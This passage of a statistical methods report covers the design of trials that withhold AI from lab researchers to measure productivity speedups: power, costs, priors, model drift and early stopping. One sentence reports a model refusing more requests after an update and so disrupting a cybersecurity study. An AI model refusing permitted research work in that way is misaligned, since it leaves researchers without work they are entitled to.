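Completed trials show the same pattern, but it is less pronounced. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of 50 biomedical trials in which adjustment typically removed 13% of the variance for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. In eight large social science experiments, the reductions ranged from under 10% to over 50%, with a median of about 25%. Machine-learning methods did no better than ordinary linear regression in the biomedical trials.

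### Matched pairs and blocks

A lab can prevent an imbalance instead of correcting for it afterward. In a matched-pairs design, the lab sorts tasks by forecast duration, pairs adjacent tasks, and flips a coin for each pair to decide which task gets AI. Blocking works the same way with groups of more than two tasks. Each pair or block contributes equally to both conditions, so neither condition can end up with most of the long tasks.

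In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues randomized the first 25 tasks within blocks, then switched to plain coin flips because the programmers' task lists were too short to form blocks. Dropping those 25 tasks changed the estimated slowdown only from 19% to 20%.

In a trial of a few hundred tasks, regression removes almost all of the noise that blocking would, because adjusting for one covariate loses only about one task's worth of information. Blocking tasks in pairs also creates practical problems. If a researcher abandons one task of a pair, a paired analysis has to discard the other as well, and anyone who knows the design can predict the second task's condition from the first task's.

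Blocking is more useful when the lab has few units to randomize. With 20 teams, for example, adjusting for each covariate uses up about a twentieth of the information. With very few teams, though, pairing can make a significant result impossible. Eight teams in four pairs can be assigned in only 16 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value from a test based on the assignment alone is 2/16, or 0.125. Without pairing, the smallest is about 0.03. Paired designs need 12 teams to reach 0.03.

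### Predictions from language models

A researcher's forecast takes time to collect and depends on the researcher's honesty. A language model could instead read each task description and predict the hours, and the lab could add that prediction to the regression. Arbour and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict outcomes in four randomized experiments. They found that the approach required no new statistical method.

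| Experiment | Variance removed by the model's prediction | Variance removed by ordinary records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on choosing green energy | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Survey on organ donation | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Marketing emails | 1.1% | 2.9% | not reported |
| Search ranking on an online platform | 1.3% | 15.5% | 16.4% |

In the surveys, the model read a profile of about 127,000 characters for each person, and the ordinary records were scores from earlier survey answers. On the search platform, the ordinary record was each user's number of purchases or similar actions before the experiment, and adjusting for that number is the method called CUPED.

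Model predictions did best where most of the relevant information was text. They are promising for withholding trials because task descriptions are text, but the researcher's forecast probably reflects most of what a model could learn from the description. If the predictions removed another 10% of the variance after forecasts, the required number of tasks would fall from 240 to about 220. They would still be worth using because they cost almost nothing. A model could also label each task as debugging, new code or analysis, and the regression could include these labels as additional covariates.

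The model must use only information that existed before randomization. If the task description was edited afterward or mentions the assigned condition, the prediction can capture part of AI's effect, as a late forecast does. A model trained on the trial's own results needs cross-fitting, which means predicting each task's outcome with a version trained on other tasks.

Model predictions that are useful as covariates can be badly wrong if they replace the AI-free group, with the model predicting how long each AI-assisted task would have taken unaided. Arbour and colleagues tested a related method, called a digital twin, which fills in each person's missing outcome with a prediction. In the green energy experiment, the real data showed that the treatment raised the share of people choosing green energy by 25 percentage points. The digital twins gave a fall of 20 points, with a slightly smaller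 standard error. For organ donation, the real data showed a rise of 4 points and the digital twins gave a fall of 28.

### Partial pooling

*Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching exercise built on METR's data, suggests a hierarchical model because 16 programmers supplied the 246 tasks. This kind of model treats each person's speed, or benefit from AI, as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates the distribution and the individual values together.

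The result is a compromise called partial pooling. With no pooling, the lab would estimate each person's speedup from their tasks alone, which is very noisy. With complete pooling, it would assign everyone the average. A hierarchical model lies between the two:

person's estimate = average + w × (person's own result − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + se²)

τ is the spread of true speedups on the log scale, and se is the standard error of one person's result. With 15 tasks and a residual standard deviation of 0.62, se is 0.32. If τ = 0.2, then w = 0.28. Suppose the average speedup is 1.25x and one researcher's own tasks show 2x. The pooled estimate for that researcher is 1.43x, because most of the apparent difference is probably luck.

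Pooling people's usual speeds in the same way avoids most of the precision loss that fixed effects cause when each person does only a few tasks. But it adds little precision to the estimate of the average speedup if the regression already includes good forecasts.

No model can do the same for individual tasks, because each task is done only once, so nobody sees how long it would have taken in the other condition. Lijo calculated that METR's data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

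*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* applies partial pooling to whole studies. It treats METR's first trial as one draw from many possible trials with different programmers, projects and methods. A single trial gives no information about how much such trials differ, so the spread has to come from a prior, a probability distribution of what is plausible before seeing the data. The paper tries five priors, one very broad and the others based on the variation among medical or economic trials.

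The estimated slowdown for METR's own tasks was 18% to 19% under all five priors, but the 95% interval for what another such trial might find depended heavily on the prior. It ran from about 8x faster with AI to nearly 10x slower under the broad prior, and from 2x faster to 2.4x slower under the narrowest, which used medical trials. A lab can mostly ignore this problem if it only wants to know the speedup of its own staff, but not if it wants to apply its result elsewhere.

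### A prior on the speedup

A lab can also use surveys or earlier trials to put a prior on the speedup. The posterior combines the prior with the data, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance). The table assumes a trial with σ = 1 that estimates a speedup of 1.25x.

| Prior: middle value (95% range) | Combined estimate, 40 tasks | Combined estimate, 630 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1.25x | 1.25x |
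| 1x (0.5x to 2x) | 1.13x | 1.24x |
| 2x (1x to 4x) | 1.54x | 1.28x |

Each of these priors carries as much weight as 32 tasks of data, enough to strongly influence the small trial's results but barely affect the large one's. Priors therefore have the most influence in small trials, where a lab is most tempted to use them.

The skeptical prior, centered on no effect, reduces exaggeration. In the earlier example of 100-task trials with a true speedup of 1.1x, it would lower an estimate of 1.62x, the average among significant results, to 1.44x.

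The optimistic prior is riskier. It puts the probability that AI speeds people up at 97.5% before the 40-task trial and 97% after it, so the high figure comes from the prior, and the trial slightly weakened the case. An optimistic prior based on surveys also carries over the surveys' errors, and METR's programmers greatly overestimated how much time AI saved them. A lab that uses a prior should fix it in advance and also publish the result without it.

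### When forecasts get worse

Researchers who have delegated their coding to AI for a year may no longer know how long a task takes by hand. If they all underestimate unaided time by the same factor, adjusting for their forecasts works as well as before, but errors that vary from task to task lower the correlation between forecast and actual time. At σ = 1, a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.6 raises the number of tasks needed from about 400 to 530. Worse forecasts may partly explain why METR's second trial was noisier than its first.

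One remedy is to also collect forecasts of how long tasks will take with AI, which researchers can base on recent experience. Both forecasts can go into the regression. The lab could also compare forecasts with actual times for a few weeks before the trial, but this would test only the AI-assisted forecasts because everyone would be using AI as usual.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

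Every covariate gives the lab another version of the result to choose from. Suppose AI has no effect, and the lab runs its analysis with and without adjusting for forecasts with an R² of 0.62. Each version has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the lab reports whichever version is significant, the chance rises to about 9%, and it rises further with each additional covariate the lab tries. Google's trial shows how easily this could happen, because its result was significant in the simple comparison but not after adjustment.

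Language models make the problem worse because a lab can get a new covariate each time it rewords a prompt. Arbour and colleagues advise researchers to specify the whole adjustment procedure in advance. For a withholding trial, this means fixing the covariates, the prompt, the model version and the rule for missing forecasts before randomization begins.

### Bias remains after adjustment

Adjustment makes the estimate more precise, but it does not remove the bias from tasks that researchers never submitted. In the earlier example of programmers who held back a fifth of their tasks, the true speedup was 1.34x and the trial's estimates centered on 1.1x. With 246 tasks and σ = 1, the 95% confidence interval would include the true value about 65% of the time. If adjustment reduces the residual standard deviation to 0.62, the interval would include it only 28% of the time, because the interval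 is narrower but the estimates still center on 1.1x.

Forecasts also can't remove bias caused by differences in quality. Some programmers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. Time saved by checking less is not a real gain if someone else has to fix the mistakes later.

Lijo proposes blindly auditing finished work from both conditions, then calculating how long a mistake would have to take to deal with to cancel the time saved. For example, if a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03) to deal with later. Measuring the extra defect rate takes a far larger sample than measuring the time saved, because it is a difference between two small percentages. If defects rise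 from 5% to 8% of tasks, detecting the change takes about 1,060 tasks per group.

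## How many researchers, tasks and weeks are needed, and what they cost

A lab of 300 researchers that runs a ten-week trial has 3,000 researcher-weeks to divide between normal work and work without AI. Working without AI reduces research output, so suppose the lab sets aside a tenth of the total, 300 researcher-weeks, for it. How much the lab learns from those weeks depends mostly on which researchers work them.

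### Two trials with 300 AI-free researcher-weeks

In a fixed-group trial, 30 randomly chosen people work without AI for all ten weeks while the other 270 work normally. In a rotating trial, each of the 300 works without AI for one randomly chosen week, so about 30 people are without it each week.

The outcome in both is the logarithm of weekly output. Output is the number of hours the researchers forecast the week's work would take without AI, so the speedup is the ratio of output with AI to output without it. Unfinished work needs partial credit because the logarithm of zero output is undefined.

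The calculations assume σ_b = 0.6 for differences between people, σ_w = 0.8 for differences between one person's weeks, and τ = 0.3 for differences in how much AI helps. No frontier lab appears to have published records from which to estimate these values. σ_b and σ_w are higher than the 0.5 and 0.6 assumed earlier for task durations because weekly output also depends on how much time meetings and illness leave for research.

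For the fixed-group trial, the parallel-trial formula with unequal groups gives:

variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/10) × (1/30 + 1/270) = 0.424 × 0.037 = 0.0157

The standard error is 0.125 and the minimum detectable effect is e^(2.80 × 0.125), or 1.42x. In the rotating trial, each person's AI-free week is set against nine normal weeks of their own:

variance = [τ² + σ_w² × (1/1 + 1/9)] / 300 = (0.09 + 0.71) / 300 = 0.0027

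The standard error is 0.052 and the minimum detectable effect is 1.16x. If the lab only wants to estimate the effect for these 300 people, it can drop τ², which lowers the minimum detectable effect to 1.15x.

Enlarging the fixed group is an inefficient way to gain precision. If half the staff lost AI for all ten weeks, the lab would use 1,500 researcher-weeks and the smallest detectable effect would still be 1.23x. Six months of past output records would lower the smallest detectable effect in the 30-person version to about 1.17x, provided the records predict AI-free output as well as they predict normal output. If they predict only 30% of the variance among people who lose AI, it would be 1.33x.

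The fixed-group trial has two advantages that the variance doesn't reflect. People can't put off coding until they get AI back, because ten weeks is too long to wait, and they have time to recover lost skills. A compromise is to take AI away from 75 people for four consecutive weeks each and compare those weeks with their other six. This also uses 300 researcher-weeks without AI and can detect an effect of about 1.21x.

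How long each person should go without AI in a parallel trial depends on what it costs to add another person. List, Sadoff and Wagner (2010), in *So you want to run an experiment, now what*, give a rule for experiments that collect several observations from each group, and it applies equally to several weeks from each person:

best number of weeks per person = √((1 − ρ)/ρ) × √(cost of adding a person / cost of one more week)

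Here ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) = 0.36, so the first factor is 1.33. If adding a person costs as much as four weeks without AI, the best trial length is under three weeks. Ten weeks would be best only if adding a person cost as much as 56 weeks without AI. Withholding AI from 100 people for three weeks also uses 300 researcher-weeks, but it can detect an effect as small as 1.30x instead of 1.42x.

### Changing the people, weeks, share and noise

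When everyone (or a random subset of the staff) loses AI for a share f of T weeks, in weeks scattered at random, the variance is:

variance = [τ² + σ_w² / (T × f × (1 − f))] / N

The baseline trial is in the top row, and each of the others changes something.

| People | Weeks | Share withheld | σ_w | AI-free researcher-weeks | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 10% | 0.8 | 300 | 1.16x |
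| 300 | 4 | 25% | 0.8 | 300 | 1.17x |
| 300 | 20 | 10% | 0.8 | 600 | 1.11x |
| 300 | 10 | 20% | 0.8 | 600 | 1.12x |
| 300 | 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 1,500 | 1.10x |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.8 | 100 | 1.28x |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 500 | 1.18x |
| 30 | 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 150 | 1.35x |
| 300 | 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 300 | 1.10x |
| 300 | 10 | 10% | 1.2 | 300 | 1.23x |

Cutting the weekly noise from 0.8 to 0.5 increases power as much as withholding AI for five times as many weeks. A four-week trial with one AI-free week per person has almost as much power as the ten-week trial, because comparing that week with three normal weeks is nearly as precise as comparing it with nine.

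Any of these trials could distinguish a 2.5x speedup from no speedup. Distinguishing 2.5x from 2x is harder. The rotating trial would do so 99% of the time with 300 people, but 42% of the time with 50.

The lab could instead randomize tasks. If everyone finishes three tasks a week and a tenth of the tasks are AI-free, the lab gets 900 AI-free tasks and 8,100 normal ones. With a residual standard deviation of 0.8 per task, the minimum detectable effect is 1.10x. If each task takes three weeks, the trial has only about 1,000 tasks, 100 of them AI-free, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 1.27x, which is worse than randomizing weeks.

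### Correlated weeks, secret AI use and dropouts

The figures so far assume that noise is independent from week to week, that everyone follows the rules and that nobody drops out. The alternatives are that noise in neighboring weeks has a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further week of separation, that researchers use AI for 20% of the work they are meant to do without it, or that 30% of participants drop out.

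The dropout figure is realistic for a trial of a few months. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* covers an October 2026 trial in which 91 of 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms completed the three-month protocol.

| Problem | Fixed group of 30 | Rotating weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42x | 1.16x |
| Correlated weeks | 1.48x | 1.14x |
| 20% of AI-free work done with AI | 1.55x | 1.20x |
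| 30% of people drop out | 1.52x | 1.19x |
| All three | 1.79x | 1.22x |

Correlation between weeks reduces power in the fixed-group trial but slightly increases it in the rotating trial, where part of the shared noise cancels. This benefit disappears if the AI-free weeks come in long blocks. If everyone lost AI for five consecutive weeks out of ten, the correlation would raise the minimum detectable effect from 1.10x to 1.13x.

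The dropout row also assumes that people leave for reasons unrelated to their work. Selective dropout would also bias the estimate, as it probably did in METR's second trial.

### When to simulate instead

A power simulation generates a dataset with a known effect, runs the planned analysis on it, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that detect the effect is the estimated power. A simulation can include problems that a formula leaves out.

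Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated about 9.8 million datasets to measure how much the usual formulas overstate power. The simulated studies track many people or firms before and after a change that affects only some of them. With 500 people or firms and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, power was 92% when periods were uncorrelated, 76% when neighboring periods had a correlation of 0.5, and 70% when that correlation was 0.7.

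A formula that takes account of the correlation can predict that loss. The loss from missing data is harder to predict. For ten periods, a correlation of 0.5 and 30% of observations missing at random, Ghose Chowdhury compared three figures:

| Units | Power, formula that ignores correlation | Power, formula that includes it | Power in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58% | 37% | 28% |
| 500 | 92% | 70% | 59% |

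The correlation is hard to estimate from a short record. When Ghose Chowdhury estimated it from five periods of earlier data, the estimates averaged about −0.12, although the true value was 0.3. A standard correction raised the average only to 0.13. A lab that estimates the correlation from the month before its trial will therefore probably plan too small a trial. A year of weekly records is much safer.

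Dropout was most harmful when people in the treated group left after bad results. With 500 units and a correlation of 0.3, the estimate was too low by about 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the true effect, and power fell to 44%. More data would not have corrected the estimate.

Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated software teams, which makes the numbers easier to compare with a lab. The model follows each code change through writing, review, testing and release. Alenezi created 5,000 teams of eight developers, most of which adopted AI at some point during a year, and drew panels of 12 to 384 teams from them, 300 panels of each size. These are the results for three questions:

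| Question | Teams | Developers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI change how often teams release software? | 12 | 96 | at least 98% |
| Does AI change the share of releases that fail (by about 4 points)? | 48 | 384 | 89% |
| Does that change in failures differ between strong and weak teams? | 192 | 1,536 | 61% |
| The same question with more teams | 384 | 3,072 | 91% |

A lab of 300 has about 37 teams of eight. If its teams resembled the simulated ones, it could easily detect a change in release frequency and would have a fair chance of detecting a change in failures. It could not identify which teams AI harms most.

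Changes in release frequency were the easiest to detect but the least informative. In Alenezi's weak team, AI-written code raised release frequency by 44%, but every additional release was an unplanned fix for an earlier one.

Real studies would probably need more teams than this. Alenezi assumed perfect measurement and known adoption dates, and nobody has directly measured the AI effects that the model takes as inputs. Also, 30% of the simulated teams never adopted AI, which gave the analysis a stable comparison group that no frontier lab has.

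A withholding trial can borrow much more from reality, because a lab already has records of normal weeks. To simulate the rotating trial, the lab would take these steps:

1. Copy ten consecutive weeks of last year's output records for all 300 people.
2. Pick an AI-free week at random for each person and divide that week's output by the speedup to be detected, such as 1.25.
3. Undo part of that reduction for people who would secretly use AI, and delete the records of people who would drop out.
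4. Run exactly the analysis planned for the trial and note whether the result is significant.
5. Repeat 1,000 times and count the significant results.

With 1,000 repetitions, the estimated power is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Running the same program with a speedup of 1x checks the analysis, which should then find a significant effect about 5% of the time. Real records already contain correlations, outages and very long tasks, so the lab doesn't need to make assumptions about them. It still has to guess how output varies in weeks without AI, since it has no records of those, and it should try several guesses.

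For a rotating trial of 300 people with log outcomes, the formula is good enough for a first plan. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) provides formulas for correlated outcomes and for groups that start treatment at different times, so these don't need simulation either. Simulation is worthwhile when the lab randomizes few teams, expects many gaps in the data, or plans an analysis that no formula covers.

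### What an AI-free week costs

If a researcher produces one unit of output in a normal week with AI, they produce 1/s units in a week without it, where s is the speedup from AI. Each week without AI therefore reduces output by 1 − 1/s units, which is a fifth of a normal week's output at a 1.25x speedup and three fifths at 2.5x.

The number of AI-free weeks that a rotating trial needs comes from setting ln s equal to 2.80 standard errors. Leaving out τ², which matters little with 300 people, this gives:

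AI-free weeks = 7.84 σ_w² / [(1 − f) × (ln s)²]

Multiplying by the loss per week gives the cost of detecting the speedup:

output lost = [7.84 σ_w² / (1 − f)] × (1 − 1/s) / (ln s)²

Larger speedups can be detected with less lost output. As s grows, the output lost per AI-free week rises toward a full week's worth, but the number of weeks needed falls much faster. For small speedups, 1 − 1/s is close to ln s, so the total loss is roughly proportional to 1/ln s. Detecting an effect half as large then takes four times as many AI-free weeks but loses only about twice as much output, because half as much is lost each week.

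Estimating the speedup precisely costs more as AI improves. With σ_w = 0.8 and f = 10%, a lab needs about 300 AI-free weeks for a 95% confidence interval that extends a factor of 1.1 in each direction, such as 1.8x to 2.2x around an estimate of 2x. That number doesn't depend on the speedup, but each AI-free week loses more work when the speedup is larger.

| True speedup | AI-free weeks to detect it | Output lost, in researcher-weeks | Output lost for an interval within a factor of 1.1 |
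|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 610 | 56 | 27 |
| 1.25x | 110 | 22 | 60 |
| 1.5x | 34 | 11 | 100 |
| 2x | 12 | 6 | 150 |
| 3x | 5 | 3 | 200 |

The smallest numbers of weeks are rough because the bell-curve calculation is unreliable for so few. Testing whether a speedup exceeds a threshold such as 2x means measuring a small difference while losing a lot of output in each AI-free week. Telling 2.5x from 2x takes 110 AI-free weeks, the same as telling 1.25x from no speedup, but it loses 67 researcher-weeks of output instead of 22.

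If the speedup is 2.5x, the lab loses 180 of its 3,000 researcher-weeks to the full rotating trial, or 6%, which is about three working days of progress over ten weeks. The delay is shorter if computing power also limits the lab. Under Greenblatt's rule, research progress depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55, so losing 6% of output slows the lab by 3.3%, or less than two days. At an assumed $20,000 per researcher-week, the lost output is worth $3.6 million.

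Organizing the trial may take as many researcher-weeks as the trial loses in output. According to METR, the biology trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for over a year, or about 200 researcher-weeks. Most of the cost was fixed, and METR considers skilled staff, especially people who can run the trial, a bigger obstacle than money. A company that recruits its own employees would avoid some of this work. But if a trial of any size needs anywhere near that much time and money, it makes little sense to save 50 researcher-weeks of output by running one too small to answer the question.

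### The best share of weeks to withhold

Researchers usually put half of their sample in each group, which gives the most precise estimate for a given sample size. When observations in one group cost more, an unequal split can reach the same precision for less money.

Let n₀ be the number of AI-free weeks and n₁ the number of normal weeks, with costs c₀ and c₁ each. The variance is σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and the total cost is c₀n₀ + c₁n₁. Doubling the trial halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the product of the two depends only on the ratio r = n₀/n₁:

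variance × cost = σ² × (c₀ + c₁ + c₀r + c₁/r)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when r = √(c₁/c₀), and the best share to withhold is r/(1 + r). List and colleagues derive the same square-root rule and show that r also depends on the noise. If AI-free weeks vary more than normal ones, r should be larger, in proportion to the ratio of the AI-free standard deviation to the normal one.

In a normal week of the trial, the lab loses only the time that researchers spend logging their work. If that is one hour in a 40-hour week, the loss is 0.025 researcher-weeks. At a 2.5x speedup, an AI-free week loses 0.625 researcher-weeks, which is 0.6 in lost output plus the logging. That is 25 times as much, so the lab should collect five normal weeks (the square root of 25) for each AI-free one, which means withholding AI in 17% of weeks. For the same precision, withholding AI in 10% of weeks would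 use 5% more researcher time, and withholding it in half would use 44% more.

The online essay *Make RCTs cheaper* recommends the rule for trials with an expensive treatment and a cheap comparison group. A withholding trial reverses these roles, because the group that goes without AI is the expensive one.

A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog recommends an even split for most trials, because an uneven split usually adds little power and an even one is safest when nobody knows how noisy each group will be. List and colleagues' figures support this for moderate differences in noise. When one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, an even split needs only 11% more participants than the best split. An even split becomes seriously inefficient at ratios like 25 to 1, which few trials have.

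If logging is automatic and normal weeks cost nothing, the rule implies withholding AI in as small a share of weeks, f, as possible, over as many weeks as possible. In practice, going below 10% gains little. The precision from each AI-free week is proportional to 1 − f, so cutting f from 50% to 10% raises it by 80%, while cutting f from 10% to 2% raises it by only 9% and makes the trial five times as long for the same number of AI-free weeks.

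### Trial length and changing models

A long trial may not measure the effect of any single AI model. METR counted four new frontier models released during the eight-week biology trial.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI's effect on human performance. Interviewees described changes to the model during a trial as one problem, and Paskov and colleagues judge that the risk grows with the length of the study. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone using AI at the same time, the comparison stays fair, but the trial estimates the effect of a changing series of models.

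Interviewees suggested that developers guarantee access to a fixed model version for the length of a study. A frontier lab could do this more easily than an outside researcher because it controls its own models. But if the lab's staff normally switch to each new model, freezing the version would give them a worse model in the AI condition than they would normally use, and could slow the whole lab.

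In METR's survey of technical workers, the median estimate of the gain in value from AI rose by a factor of 1.54 in the year to March 2026. If the speedup grows at that rate, it rises by a factor of 1.09 over a ten-week trial, and the trial's average speedup is about 4% below the final speedup. In a 40-week trial, the average would be about 15% below it. With 300 AI-free weeks, chance alone moves the ends of the confidence interval by a factor of 1.1, so growth adds little error in a ten-week trial but more than chance does in a 40-week trial.

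Measuring growth in the speedup takes more data than measuring the speedup. When the lab subtracts one quarter's estimate from the next, the variances add, so the standard error is √2 times as large if the two trials are equally precise and independent. For two rotating trials, the standard error of the difference is 0.073, and the smallest change the lab can reliably detect is 1.23x. The survey's trend implies growth of 1.11x per quarter, so the lab would have to wait about half a year between trials.

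Withholding AI from a tenth of the staff all year would let the lab track the trend continuously. It would take 1,560 AI-free researcher-weeks and could detect annual growth of about 1.23x. Two ten-week trials, at the start and end of the year, would take 600 researcher-weeks and could detect about 1.27x. They do nearly as well because the slope of a straight line is easiest to measure from its two ends, a principle List and colleagues give for experiments with varying doses. The continuous trial would be better at showing whether the speedup jumped when a particular model arrived.

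Practitioners mostly agree that these trials are difficult. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025, report that rigor conflicts with speed, because a careful study of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion, and the question may have changed by then. One interviewee noted that the same people would be more familiar with AI if they were studied again six months later, so a difference between the two results might not come from the model. Another pointed out that a trial can't be rerun on a new model the way a benchmark can, because it needs new participants. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about trials inside a lab.

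METR proposes running detailed trials about every six months and using quicker tests for each model released in between. It says this suits decisions a company can reverse, such as how strictly to safeguard a model it hosts itself. When constant evidence is needed, METR suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

Extending a trial may also add less information than expected. In the patent trial, AI raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and by 0.38 after 90 days. However, that trial measured drafting with a custom tool, and research skills may take longer to adapt.

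A lab can get cheaper evidence by randomizing the order in which staff get a new model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that companies often release products in stages anyway, so randomizing the order costs little. If a random half of the 300 get the new model two weeks before the rest, the lab can detect an improvement as small as about 1.31x, or 1.21x with six months of past records. A gap like the 1.8x between two Claude models in METR's pilot would be easy to detect, if it carried over to normal work. Like the pilot, a staged release compares only one model with another. The lab could multiply the gains from successive releases to estimate how the speedup grew, with more error at each step, but it would still need a withholding trial to measure the initial speedup.

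### Looking at the results early

A lab that loses output every week will want to stop as soon as it has an answer. But testing the results every week or two and stopping when they become significant produces many false positives. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) traces the problem to work by Peter Armitage and colleagues in 1969. If AI has no effect, a lab testing at the 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one significant result in five evenly spaced tests, and a 19% chance in ten.

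Extending a trial that just missed significance has the same effect. List and colleagues give the example of an experiment with a p-value of 0.06, where researchers may be tempted to add participants until the result is clear.

To allow for repeated looks at the data, a lab can use a group sequential design, which fixes the number and timing of the looks in advance and sets a stricter threshold at each one than a single look would need. The two best-known versions are Pocock's, which keeps the threshold constant, and O'Brien and Fleming's, which starts very strict and relaxes. For five looks, Pocock's threshold is 2.41 standard errors, while O'Brien and Fleming's falls from 4.56 to 2.04, close to the usual 1.96.

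These are the speedups the rotating trial would have to measure in order to stop at each look, assuming that past records show each person's usual output:

| After week | AI-free researcher-weeks so far | Unadjusted test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 1.25x | 1.32x | 1.69x |
| 4 | 120 | 1.17x | 1.22x | 1.30x |
| 6 | 180 | 1.14x | 1.17x | 1.19x |
| 8 | 240 | 1.12x | 1.15x | 1.14x |
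| 10 | 300 | 1.11x | 1.13x | 1.11x |

To keep 80% power, the trial's maximum size has to grow by 23% under Pocock's rule and by 3% under O'Brien and Fleming's. But if the true speedup is 2x, the trial has a 92% chance of stopping after two weeks under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, when the lab has lost about 30 researcher-weeks of output instead of 150.

Stopping that early can show only whether AI speeds people up at all. With 60 AI-free weeks, an estimate of 2x has an ordinary 95% interval from 1.6x to 2.5x, which would not settle whether the lab has passed a 2x threshold. Early estimates that pass a strict significance test also tend to be too high, for the same reason that significant estimates from small trials do. A lab that wants to know how large the speedup is should apply the stopping rule to the threshold it cares about, or not stop early.

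Some methods let the lab check its results whenever it likes. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) recommends them for online companies, where deciding in advance when to check is usually impractical. A common type, based on work by Herbert Robbins, is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval even at the sample size where it performs best, so it needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same width.

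*Confidence Horizons* (2026) develops an option between these two, with intervals that are approximately valid at every moment from a chosen start to a chosen end point. This would suit a lab whose managers can see running results on an internal page. For a ten-week trial with weekly data, five scheduled looks are probably enough.

A lab can also base the decision to stop on the standard error alone, continuing, for example, until it falls to 0.05, whatever the estimated speedup. This barely affects the false-positive rate, because the lab can't tell from the noise in the data which way the estimate is heading. It also protects the lab if it guessed σ_w wrong. If the true value is 1.2 instead of 0.8, the trial needs 2.25 times as many AI-free weeks, and the lab would discover this within the first few weeks.

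Whichever rule the lab chooses, outsiders have to trust that the lab followed it. List and colleagues note that it is hard to verify afterward that an experiment followed its planned procedure. A lab could deposit the schedule of interim analyses, the thresholds and the analysis code with an outside evaluator before randomization begins.
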